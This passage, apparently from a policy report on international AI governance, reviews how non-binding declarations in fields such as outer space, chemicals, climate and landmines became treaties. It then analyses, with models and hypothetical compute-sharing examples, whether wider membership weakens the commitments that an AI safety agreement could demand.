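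We also can't separate the effects of membership, subject and voting rule, because the two cases differ in all three. A treaty conference on autonomous weapons that decided by majority vote would be more informative, because it would change the voting rule but keep the subject the same. If it produced strict prohibitions and the main military powers stayed out, the consensus rule would explain why the Geneva texts are weak, but not why no rules bind those powers.

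## When non-binding declarations became treaties in other fields

The Council of Europe's convention and the Geneva talks are too recent to show much about how long states take to turn a declaration into a treaty, or why they do it. Other fields have a longer record. The table covers six non-binding texts that states followed with a treaty and three that have no treaty so far.

| Non-binding text | Treaty, adopted or opened for signature | In force | Time from text to treaty | Time from text to entry into force |
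|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, December 1948 | Two human rights covenants, December 1966 | January and March 1976 | 18 years | 27 years |
| General Assembly resolution on the spread of nuclear weapons, December 1961 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | March 1970 | 6½ years | 8 years |
| General Assembly principles on outer space, December 1963 | Outer Space Treaty, January 1967 | October 1967 | 3 years | Nearly 4 years |
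| Voluntary procedure for trade in hazardous chemicals, 1989 | Rotterdam Convention, September 1998 | February 2004 | 9 years | About 15 years |
| Forest Principles, June 1992 | None | – | None after 34 years | – |
| Ottawa Declaration on landmines, October 1996 | Mine Ban Treaty, December 1997 | March 1999 | 14 months | 2½ years |
| UN Declaration on Human Cloning, March 2005 | None | – | None after 21 years | – |
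| Copenhagen Accord on climate change, December 2009 | Paris Agreement, December 2015 | November 2016 | 6 years | 7 years |
| UN norms on state behaviour in cyberspace, July 2015 | None | – | None after 11 years | – |

### Human rights

The UN had planned a human rights treaty before it finished the Universal Declaration, though people often cite the Declaration as soft law that gradually became hard. Tomuschat recounts in *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* that a drafting committee decided in June 1947 to prepare two documents, a declaration of general principles and a convention with binding duties. The UN's Commission on Human Rights agreed, because many governments were willing to accept a declaration as long as it came before a convention and did not replace one. In the resolution adopting the declaration, the General Assembly also asked for work on the convention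 to continue.

Governments still needed 18 years to turn the declaration into treaties. They first argued over whether to write one treaty or two. Western governments said that a state could respect civil and political rights immediately, whereas economic and social rights were more like goals to work towards. The Assembly chose a single treaty in 1950 but switched to two in 1952. The Commission finished both drafts in 1954, and an Assembly committee then spent most of the next twelve years on them. Both Western and communist governments doubted whether the treaties would be useful. Tomuschat credits pressure from Third World countries, many of them newly independent, with bringing the two camps to agree.

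In December 1966, the General Assembly adopted the economic and social covenant by 105 votes to none and the civil and political covenant by 106 to none. An optional protocol, which lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee about a state that has joined it, passed by 66 votes to 2, with 38 abstentions. Many governments were willing to accept binding duties but did not want an outside body to hear complaints about how they carried them out, even though the committee's views are not binding.

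Each covenant then needed 35 ratifications, which took more than nine years. During that time, the declaration itself had effects through national constitutions and customary law.

### Outer space

The UN General Assembly adopted its principles on outer space without a vote on 13 December 1963 (*Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States*, 1963). Under the principles, no country could claim the Moon, and each state was responsible for damage its spacecraft caused. In a separate resolution that year, the Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The UN's space office describes the 1967 Outer Space Treaty as "largely based" on the declaration, with a few additions (UNOOSA's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*).

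Governments wanted a treaty so soon because a Moon landing was getting close. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, reports that officials feared astronauts might land before a binding agreement barred their government from claiming territory. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, warned in December 1965 that states would need a treaty within a few years. Less than two months later, a Soviet spacecraft made the first soft landing on the Moon. In *Statement by the President on the Need for a Treaty Governing Exploration*, Johnson (1966) said on 7 May that "the time is ripe for action". The Russian lawyer Kolosov (1997) records that the Soviet Union proposed its own binding treaty on 30 May. Both governments submitted drafts on 16 June.

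The drafts were so similar that Goldberg later said the two delegations were in 80% agreement when talks began in July. Much of the wording came from the UN resolutions and from the 1959 treaty that closed Antarctica to military activity. The earlier declaration therefore saved the negotiators a good deal of work, although it was not why they started negotiating.

Two disputes held up the talks in August. The United States wanted access to any base on the Moon at all times, while the Soviet Union wanted visits only "on a basis of reciprocity". The Soviet Union also wanted every country that let the Americans build a satellite-tracking station to offer the same right to Soviet engineers. The United States replied that it could not grant access to other countries' land. The Soviet Union eventually dropped the demand about tracking stations, and the United States accepted reciprocal visits to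 Moon bases with reasonable notice. The General Assembly approved the treaty unanimously in December, and the US Senate consented by 88 votes to none the following April.

The historian Walter McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space. His criticism had some merit, because neither superpower had much use for nuclear weapons in orbit when missiles on land or in submarines were cheaper and more accurate. Two days before the signing ceremony, the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile designed to carry a warhead partway round the Earth and approach the United States from the south. The American defence secretary later said this did not violate the treaty because the missile would not complete an orbit.

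McDougall also mocked the idea that, without a treaty, armed astronauts would have fought over the Moon. This criticism is less convincing, because the rule against territorial claims was easy for states to accept only because they agreed to it before anyone had landed. A country that already had a base and a flag on the Moon would probably have been much harder to persuade to give up a claim.

### Hazardous chemicals

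In 1984 a gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The disaster inspired a voluntary code on pesticides from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), according to Hough, who has studied the politics of the chemical trade. In 1989 the FAO and the UN Environment Programme added a procedure called prior informed consent to the code and to similar guidelines on other chemicals.

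Suppose Germany banned a pesticide at home but a German company still wanted to sell it in Ghana. Under the voluntary procedure, the two UN bodies would send Ghana information about the pesticide and the reasons for the ban. Ghana would decide whether to accept future shipments, and the UN bodies would circulate its decision to other governments. If Ghana refused, the procedure would rely on Germany to stop the exports, whereas a treaty would oblige it to do so.

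Governments started moving towards a treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. The Rotterdam Convention's official history describes the summit as calling for a legally binding instrument by 2000, but the summit's text mentioned only "possible mandatory applications" of the voluntary procedure. Industry's change of position may have mattered more. Chemical companies at first opposed prior informed consent, but in the early 1990s they came to support it as a binding rule after a campaign by the Pesticide Action Network, an alliance of non-governmental organisations. The European Community had also written the voluntary procedure into its own law in 1992, which gave European exporters a reason to want competitors elsewhere to face the same requirements. It is hard to say how much this influenced them.

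Negotiators began in March 1996 and finished two years later. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–14 March 1998* (1998), an independent account of the final session, judged that the convention "does not significantly exceed the scope of the existing voluntary procedure". Some countries had wanted a general treaty on managing chemicals, and developing countries had asked for money and technology as well as information. One of their delegates called the result "the best they could get". The dispute procedure was also weak, because a commission could only recommend a settlement and any party could refuse to go to court or arbitration.

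Sixty-one countries signed the convention that September (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 10–11 September 1998*, 1998). It initially covered 22 pesticides and five industrial chemicals. Governments applied its rules voluntarily while waiting for enough ratifications, and more than 170 countries named officials to handle the paperwork. Daily practice therefore changed little when the treaty took legal effect in 2004.

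The convention may still have affected trade. Economists later estimated that when an exporting country ratified it, shipments of the listed chemicals from richer to poorer countries fell by about 7%. This is only moderate evidence that the binding form mattered, because a government that ratifies may be tightening its own chemical laws at the same time.

### Climate change

The Copenhagen Accord of December 2009 looked like a failure at the time. More than 100 leaders had come to the conference, and many had expected a treaty. Instead, the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on the main points of a three-page political statement. A few countries, including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, objected, so the full conference could only "take note" of it. The Accord set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C and invited countries to submit their own targets and plans for limiting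 emissions.

The Paris Agreement kept this method. Each party must prepare a national target, submit a new one every five years and report on its progress, but the most important promise, meeting the target, is not legally binding. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* argues that this has reduced the treaty's likely effectiveness. It concedes that studies comparing compliance with binding and non-binding rules have mixed results, but holds that precise duties and an effective response to non-compliance are essential.

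In the last hours of the Paris climate conference in 2015, American officials found that a sentence on rich countries' emission targets used "shall". They insisted on "should", because under the US Constitution a legal duty to cut emissions would probably have required the Senate's consent, which President Obama could not have obtained. Obama then joined the Paris Agreement on his own authority. Trump has since taken the United States out of it twice, most recently in January 2026.

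After Copenhagen, solar power became much cheaper, and in 2014 the United States and China announced their climate plans together. Negotiators could also continue their work at the annual meetings of the parties to the 1992 climate convention, who had agreed in 2011 to finish a new agreement "with legal force" by 2015. The biggest concession was to let each country decide how much to promise, which made it easy for almost every country to join.

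### Forests, cloning and cyberspace

The G7 called for a forest convention in 1990. Malaysia, India and other developing countries refused to negotiate one at the Rio summit. They saw it as an attempt by rich countries, which had cleared many of their own forests, to control how poorer countries used theirs. Governments settled for a "non-legally binding authoritative statement of principles", usually known as the Forest Principles.

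The UN held forest negotiations in two temporary bodies from 1995, then created a permanent one, the UN Forum on Forests, in 2000. Malaysia later came to support a convention, but by then the United States and Brazil were among those against it. In 2007 governments adopted another non-binding text. A permanent body can keep a subject on the agenda for decades without producing a treaty if the countries that matter most do not want one.

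On human cloning, governments agreed on much more but still failed to agree on a treaty. France and Germany proposed in 2001 that the UN draft a treaty against reproductive cloning, creating a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Hardly any government defended the practice. But the United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, which Britain, China and several other countries allowed. Neither camp would accept the other's treaty. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a vaguely worded declaration against all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain said it would not follow the declaration.

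Nearly everyone supported a ban on reproductive cloning, but it never became a global treaty because supporters of a wider ban would not let it pass alone. The Council of Europe had already made a binding protocol against reproductive cloning in 1998, which took effect in 2001. Governments with similar laws could therefore agree on a binding ban in a regional forum even though the UN could not.

The leading powers agreed on a text for cyberspace but disagreed about what should follow. In 2015 experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, approved 11 voluntary norms. Under one of them, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure. On 23 December the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. That same day, hackers cut electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian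 military intelligence officers over the attack.

Russia has long wanted a new treaty on information security. The United States and its allies say existing law and voluntary norms are enough, and suspect that Russia would use a treaty to justify controlling what people read online. It is also hard to prove quickly who is behind a cyberattack, so a state might comply with a treaty while a rival secretly broke it. In 2025 governments agreed to make their UN discussions permanent, but they did not open treaty negotiations.

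### The hotline, the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The hotline, a pair of telegraph links between Washington and Moscow, did not limit any weapons. It was useful whether or not it led to anything else, because President Johnson and the Soviet leadership used it during the 1967 war in the Middle East, partly to prevent misunderstandings about American naval movements.

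The test ban treaty followed the hotline agreement by six weeks, but that timing is weak evidence that the hotline agreement produced the treaty. The governments had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958 and had tried a voluntary pause, which the Soviet Union ended in 1961 by resuming its tests. The missile crisis then gave both governments a reason to pursue a hotline and a test ban.

The main obstacle to a ban had been disagreement over inspection. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. In July, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and, in less than two weeks, agreed on a treaty that avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. It banned explosions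 in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which each country could detect from outside the other's territory.

The three governments opened their treaty to all states in August, and about 100 others signed within a few months. Most of them gave up nothing by joining, because they had no nuclear weapons to test. France and China, whose behaviour the treaty would have changed most, refused to join and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

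The Non-Proliferation Treaty started with a wider group, the UN General Assembly, which in 1961 unanimously approved an Irish resolution calling for an international agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The superpowers could not settle its terms until the United States gave up plans for a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germany would have taken part. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made the problem more urgent. On 24 August 1967 the Americans and Soviets presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference of mostly smaller states, but left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

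In negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with the superpowers, the other states obtained a promise of cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology, a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, and a conference after five years to review how the treaty was working. These additions made the treaty more attractive to countries giving up the right to build a bomb. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three now have nuclear weapons. France and China stayed out until 1992.

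### Landmines

The landmine treaty is the best-known example of states leaving a forum where the need for consensus had blocked progress. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons, tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them. Military powers including the United States, Russia and China wanted to keep using at least some types.

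That October, 50 governments met in Ottawa and declared that they wanted a ban as soon as possible. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a treaty before the end of 1997. He did not have the great powers' approval and did not intend to wait for it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups, helped recruit governments and publicised the injuries mines caused civilians.

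Negotiators finished the text of the mine ban treaty in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a delay before the main duties applied, but withdrew its proposals when the other states refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, which completely bans using, producing, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines.

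The Mine Ban Treaty's rules were much stricter than anything the consensus forum had produced, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined. Members have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and for many years few governments anywhere laid new ones. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty can therefore keep members that are far from any threat while losing those with the strongest reason to use the weapon.

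### What preceded the treaties

Five conditions might help a declaration become a treaty: a shock, agreement among the leading powers, support from industry, low compliance costs, and a standing body that can negotiate. The table applies them to each case. Some of the judgments are debatable, particularly those on cost.

| Case | Shock | Leading powers agreed | Industry wanted uniform rules | Compliance was cheap | Standing body |
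|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights covenants | Second World War, before the declaration | Late and reluctantly | Not relevant | For some states; others had to change a great deal | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | China's nuclear test | The US and USSR did | Mixed; some feared inspections | For the superpowers | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty | Approach of a Moon landing | Yes | Not a major factor | Yes | Yes |
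| Rotterdam Convention | Bhopal, before the voluntary procedure | On the text; the US has not ratified | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Mine Ban Treaty | No single event | No | Not a major factor | For most signatories | No; states made their own forum |
| Paris Agreement | No single event | Yes | Partly | Yes; states set their own targets | Yes |
| Forests (no treaty) | No | No | Divided | No | Yes |
| Cloning (no treaty) | First cloned mammal, before the talks | No | Divided over research | Only for a ban on reproductive cloning | Temporary committee |
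| Cyberspace (no treaty) | Repeated attacks | On the norms, not on a treaty | Some companies | No | Yes, in recent years |

The two groups differ most in how much states had to give up to comply. In five of the six treaties, most of the states that joined, or the states with the most power over the text, had to give up little they wanted. The covenants are the clearest exception, although governments could ratify them without accepting the procedure for individual complaints. Rules that are easy to follow at first can still be useful, because a state may want to break them 20 years later, as the countries that left the landmine treaty did.

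This argument is somewhat circular, because once a treaty has succeeded or failed, it is easy to infer from the result how much states had to give up. Evidence from before the outcome is more reliable. American and Soviet planners already had better options than orbiting bombs in 1966, and the European Community was applying the chemical procedure before the treaty talks began. The judgment on landmines is weaker, since some signatories had large stockpiles and armies that wanted to keep them.

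The next factor is agreement among the leading powers. It made the space and non-proliferation treaties possible, and its absence has held up treaties on cyberspace and forests. The landmine treaty shows that a large group of states can go ahead without those powers, but the resulting treaty does not bind them. The table gives little support to the idea that a standing body is enough, because forests have had one for most of the past three decades without getting a treaty. The effect of shocks is hard to assess. Two of the largest, the Second World War and Bhopal, came before the non-binding texts and help explain why states wrote them, but not why states later made them law.

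Industry support clearly mattered for chemicals, but in other fields it mattered less or had mixed effects. Microsoft called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" on cyberattacks in 2017 but did not persuade governments to negotiate one, and they had little commercial reason to give up hacking tools that their own spies used.

The purpose of the original text also helps indicate whether a treaty will follow. The Universal Declaration, the Irish resolution and the Ottawa Declaration all came with a request or plan for a binding agreement, whereas the Forest Principles and the cloning declaration were substitutes for treaties that governments had failed to agree on. The UN's AI resolutions contain no request for a treaty on advanced AI. Purpose doesn't determine the outcome, however, since the Copenhagen Accord was also a substitute for a failed treaty, and governments used its method in the Paris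 Agreement six years later.

### How often declarations harden

We chose these nine cases because they are well known or offer useful contrasts, so "six out of nine" is not an estimate of how often declarations become treaties. Historians and lawyers write far more about declarations that led to treaties than about forgotten ones. Someone who studied only the successes might conclude that a standing body produces treaties, because most of them had one, and would miss the forest talks, which had a standing body but produced no treaty.

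No known published study has counted how many of a complete set of international declarations became treaties. The nearest counts are of organisations. *The new terrain of global governance* finds that one-third of the international organisations now operating were founded with non-binding instruments, and *Cooperation under autonomy* compiles a dataset of informal bodies such as the G20. These studies show that states rely heavily on informal arrangements, but a group like the G20 can meet for decades without anyone intending to turn its statements into law.

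A research project that the Carnegie Endowment described in 2000 used case studies from several fields and found that soft law usually supplemented binding law by filling gaps or adding new norms. Few soft-law agreements stood entirely alone. The Paris Agreement fits this pattern, since it grew out of a climate convention already in force. But the project chose its cases too, so its findings describe those cases and can't be used to calculate a general rate.

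ESA's *Declarations and Legal Principles* lists five sets of UN principles or declarations on space, adopted between 1963 and 1996. Only the first became the basis of a general treaty, the Outer Space Treaty. The other four, which cover satellite television, observing the Earth from space, nuclear power sources and international cooperation, are still non-binding. The well-known treaty is therefore the exception among these five, but five texts from one field are far too few to predict what will happen in another.

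Even a larger count would depend on which texts researchers included. The General Assembly adopts around 300 resolutions a year, many of them on budgets, appointments or subjects it returns to annually. If researchers counted them all, the share that became treaties would be tiny. It would be higher if they counted only texts that set out rules for how states should behave, and probably higher still if they counted only texts that asked for a treaty.

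It is too early to call the cyberspace norms a permanent failure, because they are 11 years old and the Universal Declaration took 18 years to produce a treaty. The Forest Principles are much better evidence that some declarations stay non-binding, since they have had almost twice as long as the Universal Declaration needed, with regular negotiations for most of that time.

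## Whether wider membership makes commitments weaker

In most of the cases where a declaration became a treaty, the states that joined gave up little they wanted. One explanation is that negotiators drop the demanding parts of a text to get more states to sign. Political scientists call this the trade-off between breadth, the number of states an agreement covers, and depth, how much it changes what they would otherwise do. If the trade-off always holds, a UN agreement on advanced AI will require less of its members than an agreement among a few willing states. The theory behind the trade-off is strong for some kinds of rules and weak for others.

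### High compliance and shallow promises

By the early 1990s, several scholars had noticed that states keep most of their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. Abram and Antonia Chayes, two of the best known, thought most breaches came from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances. They wanted governments to respond with consultation and technical help rather than punishment.

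*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts the finding but not the conclusion. States choose what to promise, so a good record of compliance may mean only that they promised what they already intended to do. The paper uses the analogy of a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She counts the mistakes at 15 concerts, finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless, though her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

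Some of their evidence comes from arms control. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have let the superpowers' nuclear arsenals grow by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more, and its parties broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers, for example, weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

Downs and his co-authors also model two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if each country can respond to cheating by suspending the treaty for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even the threat of ending the treaty permanently can support a cut of only about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning applies to any agreement in which each party would like to cheat while the others comply.

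The START treaty of 1991 is an awkward exception because it cut strategic warheads by about 40% with no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaty. Their reply is reasonable, but it also shows how hard it is to measure depth.

Compliance with AI declarations is hard to interpret for the same reason. The commitments in a text like the New Delhi declaration are so easy to meet that keeping them does not show whether a government would keep harder ones.

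### Starting small

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) proposes reducing the trade-off by having the states most committed to cooperation form a group first, then admit others in order of how close their preferences are to the group's. The paper assesses this idea using the history of the European Union and 20 environmental agreements.

Voting rules can keep a group's commitments strict as it admits new members. Suppose the five states that want the strictest rules form a group, adopt the level that the third strictest prefers, and require a two-thirds majority to change it. They then admit three states that want something looser. The newcomers and the two least strict founders have five of the eight votes, too few to weaken the rule. If all eight had founded the group and chosen a level by simple majority, they would have started with a looser one.

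This depends on newcomers accepting a rule they cannot change. Unlike a district that loses a vote in a national parliament and must still obey the law, a state can refuse to join a treaty it dislikes. The founders therefore need to offer something outsiders want, as the European Community did with access to its market.

### Agreements that no one can enforce from outside

There is no world government to make states join treaties or keep them. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore models agreements that must give countries their own reasons to join and comply. In his models, these agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, similarly finds that when countries are identical and there are no outside penalties, the only stable groups have two or three members, however many countries there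 are.

An invented example shows why. Ten identical countries share a polluted sea, and each unit of pollution that any of them cuts is worth 1 to every country. Each further unit costs more to cut than the last, so cutting one unit costs a country 0.5 in total, two cost 2, three cost 4.5 and ten cost 50. A country acting alone would cut one unit. A group chooses the cut that is best for its members together, which is two units each for two members, three each for three members, and so on. If a country leaves, it goes back to cutting one unit, and each remaining member cuts one unit less because the group is smaller.

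| Members | Units each member cuts | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Each of the ten countries gets 9.5 with no agreement and would get far more with full cooperation. But a country that left the group of ten would save 49.5 in costs and lose only 18 in benefits, because the other nine would still be making large cuts. Every member has the same incentive to leave, so the group shrinks until two or three are left.

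Here, a shallower treaty among all ten countries leaves every country better off than a strict one among three. If all ten cut just two units each, each gets 18, whereas with the group of three, members get 11.5 and outsiders 15.5. The shallower treaty still needs a small penalty for leaving, because a country that left would gain 0.5 as long as the others carried on. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* also finds, in a more elaborate model, that broad and shallow agreements can do better than narrow and deep ones.

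In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett shows that, depending on the problem, full cooperation can be unsustainable among three countries or sustainable among 200. But he finds that worldwide cooperation sustains itself only when the gains from it are small.

A ban on releasing models that could help someone make a pathogen is like the case of the polluted sea, because it would also protect people in countries that refused to adopt it. A shared system for classifying AI incidents, by contrast, is useful to a government only if other governments use the same categories. Members therefore have little reason to leave, and each new member makes the system more useful, so wide membership should be much easier to combine with a strong commitment.

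### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposes to deter free-riding by penalizing countries that stay out of his club. Members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can impose through a tax or tradable permits. They also charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff is meant to get countries to join, so it does not depend on how much carbon was emitted in making a product.

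He tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model that divides the world into 15 regions:

- With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price.
- At $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a tariff of 2 to 3% was enough to achieve nearly all the possible gains.
- At $50, a tariff of 5% achieved more than 90% of them.
- At $100, even a 10% tariff did not persuade every region to join.

In one example, the other high-income countries have already formed a club with a $25 carbon price, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off if the club had no tariff on non-members, but $44.1 billion better off if the tariff were 4%. This is partly because the United States would avoid paying the tariff and partly because it would collect the tariff from others.

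The club reduces the trade-off but does not remove it. A higher required carbon price makes membership more expensive but doesn't change the cost of facing the tariff, so more countries choose to pay the tariff. At medium tariffs, the global average carbon price was lower when the club required $100 than when it required $50.

These results assume that outsiders do not retaliate and that governments first amend trade law to allow the tariff. Nordhaus himself warns of the danger to the world trading system. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The assumption about retaliation would be especially doubtful for an AI club that penalised China, which could respond by restricting exports of rare earths. No existing AI group has a penalty comparable to this tariff.

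### Five states and one safety rule

In a hypothetical AI case, five states hold all the world's advanced computing power, and each would accept safety rules up to a certain strictness.

| State | Share of computing | Strictest rule it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10 |
| B | 30% | 8 |
| C | 10% | 6 |
| D | 5% | 3 |
| E | 5% | 1 |

Any group adopts the level that its least willing member will accept. The agreement's effect is that level multiplied by the share of computing the agreement covers. A and B together would adopt level 8 and cover 80%, so the effect would be 6.4. The next table shows the effect for other groups and under two changes to the assumptions.

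| Group | Original case | Strictness order reversed | Benefits add 5 to what C, D and E accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.4 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| A, B and C | 5.4 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| A, B, C and D | 2.85 | 0.95 | 7.6 |
| All five | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

In the original case, the smallest group does best. Adding E to the other four raises coverage by only five percentage points but lowers the rule from 3 to 1. Even A alone, acting through national law, would score 5.0. The result depends on all members having to follow the same rule, and on the states with the most computing power also being the most willing to regulate it.

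Now suppose developers move abroad to avoid the pair's rules, and the pair's coverage falls to 60% of computing. Its effect drops to 4.8, below the 5.4 that A, B and C would achieve if they kept their full coverage. The pair does better than the three only if it keeps more than 67.5% of computing. Whether it does depends on how easily developers can move and whether they would move to C.

If the order of strictness is reversed, so that A accepts only level 1 and E accepts level 10, the full group does better than the pair. Leaving out A is best, because the other four could then adopt level 3 and achieve 1.5, although half the world's computing would be outside their rules. This case is closer to the present than the original one, because the United States has most of the computing power and its government is among the least willing to accept binding rules.

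When membership benefits make C, D and E willing to accept higher levels, the best group has four states. E would now accept level 6, but the other four can agree on level 8, so lowering the level to admit E would still lose more than E's membership adds. The benefits could be chips, market access or technical help, but they must be valuable enough to change what a government will accept.

The score has two important weaknesses. It treats a rule that covers 95% of computing as 95% as good as one that covers everything, which would be badly wrong if a single model trained in E could help start a pandemic. It also gives A full credit for rules that A might have adopted without an agreement, so it measures the strength of the rules, not depth as Downs and his co-authors use the term.

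### When states can have different duties

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If members can have different duties, a reluctant state can promise a little without weakening what the others promise. In the five-state example, if each state followed the strictest rule it would accept, the total effect would be 8.2, higher than for any group with a single rule, and each new member would increase it.

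Gilligan's model has five polluting countries. Without a treaty, four of them emit 1 unit each and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four lowers the total to about 3.5, while one that includes all five lowers it to about 2.2. The fifth country cuts its emissions by only a third, but this benefits the others enough that the country proposing the treaty can ask them for larger cuts. Three of the first four therefore cut their emissions to 0.11, compared with 0.33 in the smaller treaty.

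Trade negotiations offer some support. The 23 founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947 did not have to set identical tariffs, and no core member excluded a country for being too protectionist. The euro is different because its members share one money supply, and the EU set strict economic conditions for joining it.

The model has a serious limitation, which Gilligan acknowledges. If any invited country refuses the treaty, the others cannot go ahead in that round, so no country can benefit from a treaty it has turned down. In his numerical example, the fifth country would be better off outside if the other four could proceed without it. Gilligan therefore has a good answer to the claim that reluctant members weaken everyone else's duties, but not to Barrett's argument about free-riding.

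An AI treaty could give its members different duties. The United States and China could test their most capable models before release, countries with large data centres could report who rents them, and others could investigate misuse. But governments would need a common test to accept one another's results, and tailored duties take longer to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering all states the same deal gives those that could easily comply more incentive than they need, while separate bilateral deals multiply the work of negotiating.

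### Evidence from environmental treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, studied 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They counted how many countries had ratified each by 2006, then estimated how that number varied with the treaty's design, allowing for its subject and how long countries had been able to join it.

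| Feature of the treaty | Estimated difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant difference |
| Enforcement | No significant difference |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Help for all members | 79% more |
| Help for developing countries | About 7.5 times as many |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

The result for targets supports the trade-off, but the results for monitoring and enforcement do not. However, the researchers could record only whether a treaty had monitoring and enforcement provisions, not how strong they were, and they acknowledge that many may be "little more than nominal". A government that expects nobody to use an enforcement clause has no reason to avoid a treaty because of it.

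Negotiators may also have weakened the treaties before any country had to decide whether to ratify. Bernauer and colleagues think this probably makes their estimate for targets too small. They quote the 1996 paper by Downs and co-authors, according to which a plan to protect the Mediterranean won consensus by "eliminating any meaningful restrictions on dumping". In a study of ratifications, wide support for such a plan would count as a success.

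The estimated effect of help to developing countries is so large that the help probably doesn't account for all of it. Treaties that need wide participation are also more likely to offer money and technology, and the study could not fully separate the two effects. Still, the estimate was larger among the poorest countries, which is what one would expect if the help mattered. This suggests that funding for AI capacity, which the Group of 77 has requested, could bring more countries into an agreement without weakening its safety rules.

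The study counts the Kyoto Protocol as a treaty with specific targets, yet it had 109 ratifications in the data, far more than the 64 the statistical model predicted. Only richer countries had emission targets under Kyoto, so most of the others could join without promising much. This fits Gilligan's argument about different duties, and it also shows that the number of ratifications is a poor measure of a treaty's depth.

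The trade-off between wide membership and deep commitments may also change as an agreement develops. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that a large group of states faces this trade-off in its first trade agreement, because the states' preferences differ, but they expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. This would favour starting with a small group on AI, although the argument may not carry over from trade, where partners gain market access from each new deal. AI regulators may have no similar gain.

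### Havens and latecomers

Supporters of universal rules reply that, fairness aside, leaving states out creates problems later. One is that excluded states may become havens for developers who want to avoid the rules. In shipping, for example, owners have long registered ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly to avoid stricter rules and higher costs at home. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships that entered their ports, wherever the owners had registered them. This worked because the ships needed to use European ports.

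The EU's AI Act similarly covers models that foreign developers offer in Europe. A small group of states with a large market can therefore limit the problem of havens when companies want to sell in that market. It can do much less about a criminal who runs a downloaded model abroad, or a government that trains one for its own intelligence service. The excluded states would have to join or cooperate to address those risks.

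States may also resist rules they did not help to write. The six founders of the European Community agreed on equal access to one another's fishing waters in 1970, just as Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Norway were starting talks to join. All four had important fishing grounds. Norwegian voters rejected membership two years later, and fishing was one of the main reasons. Britain joined but argued about the policy for decades.

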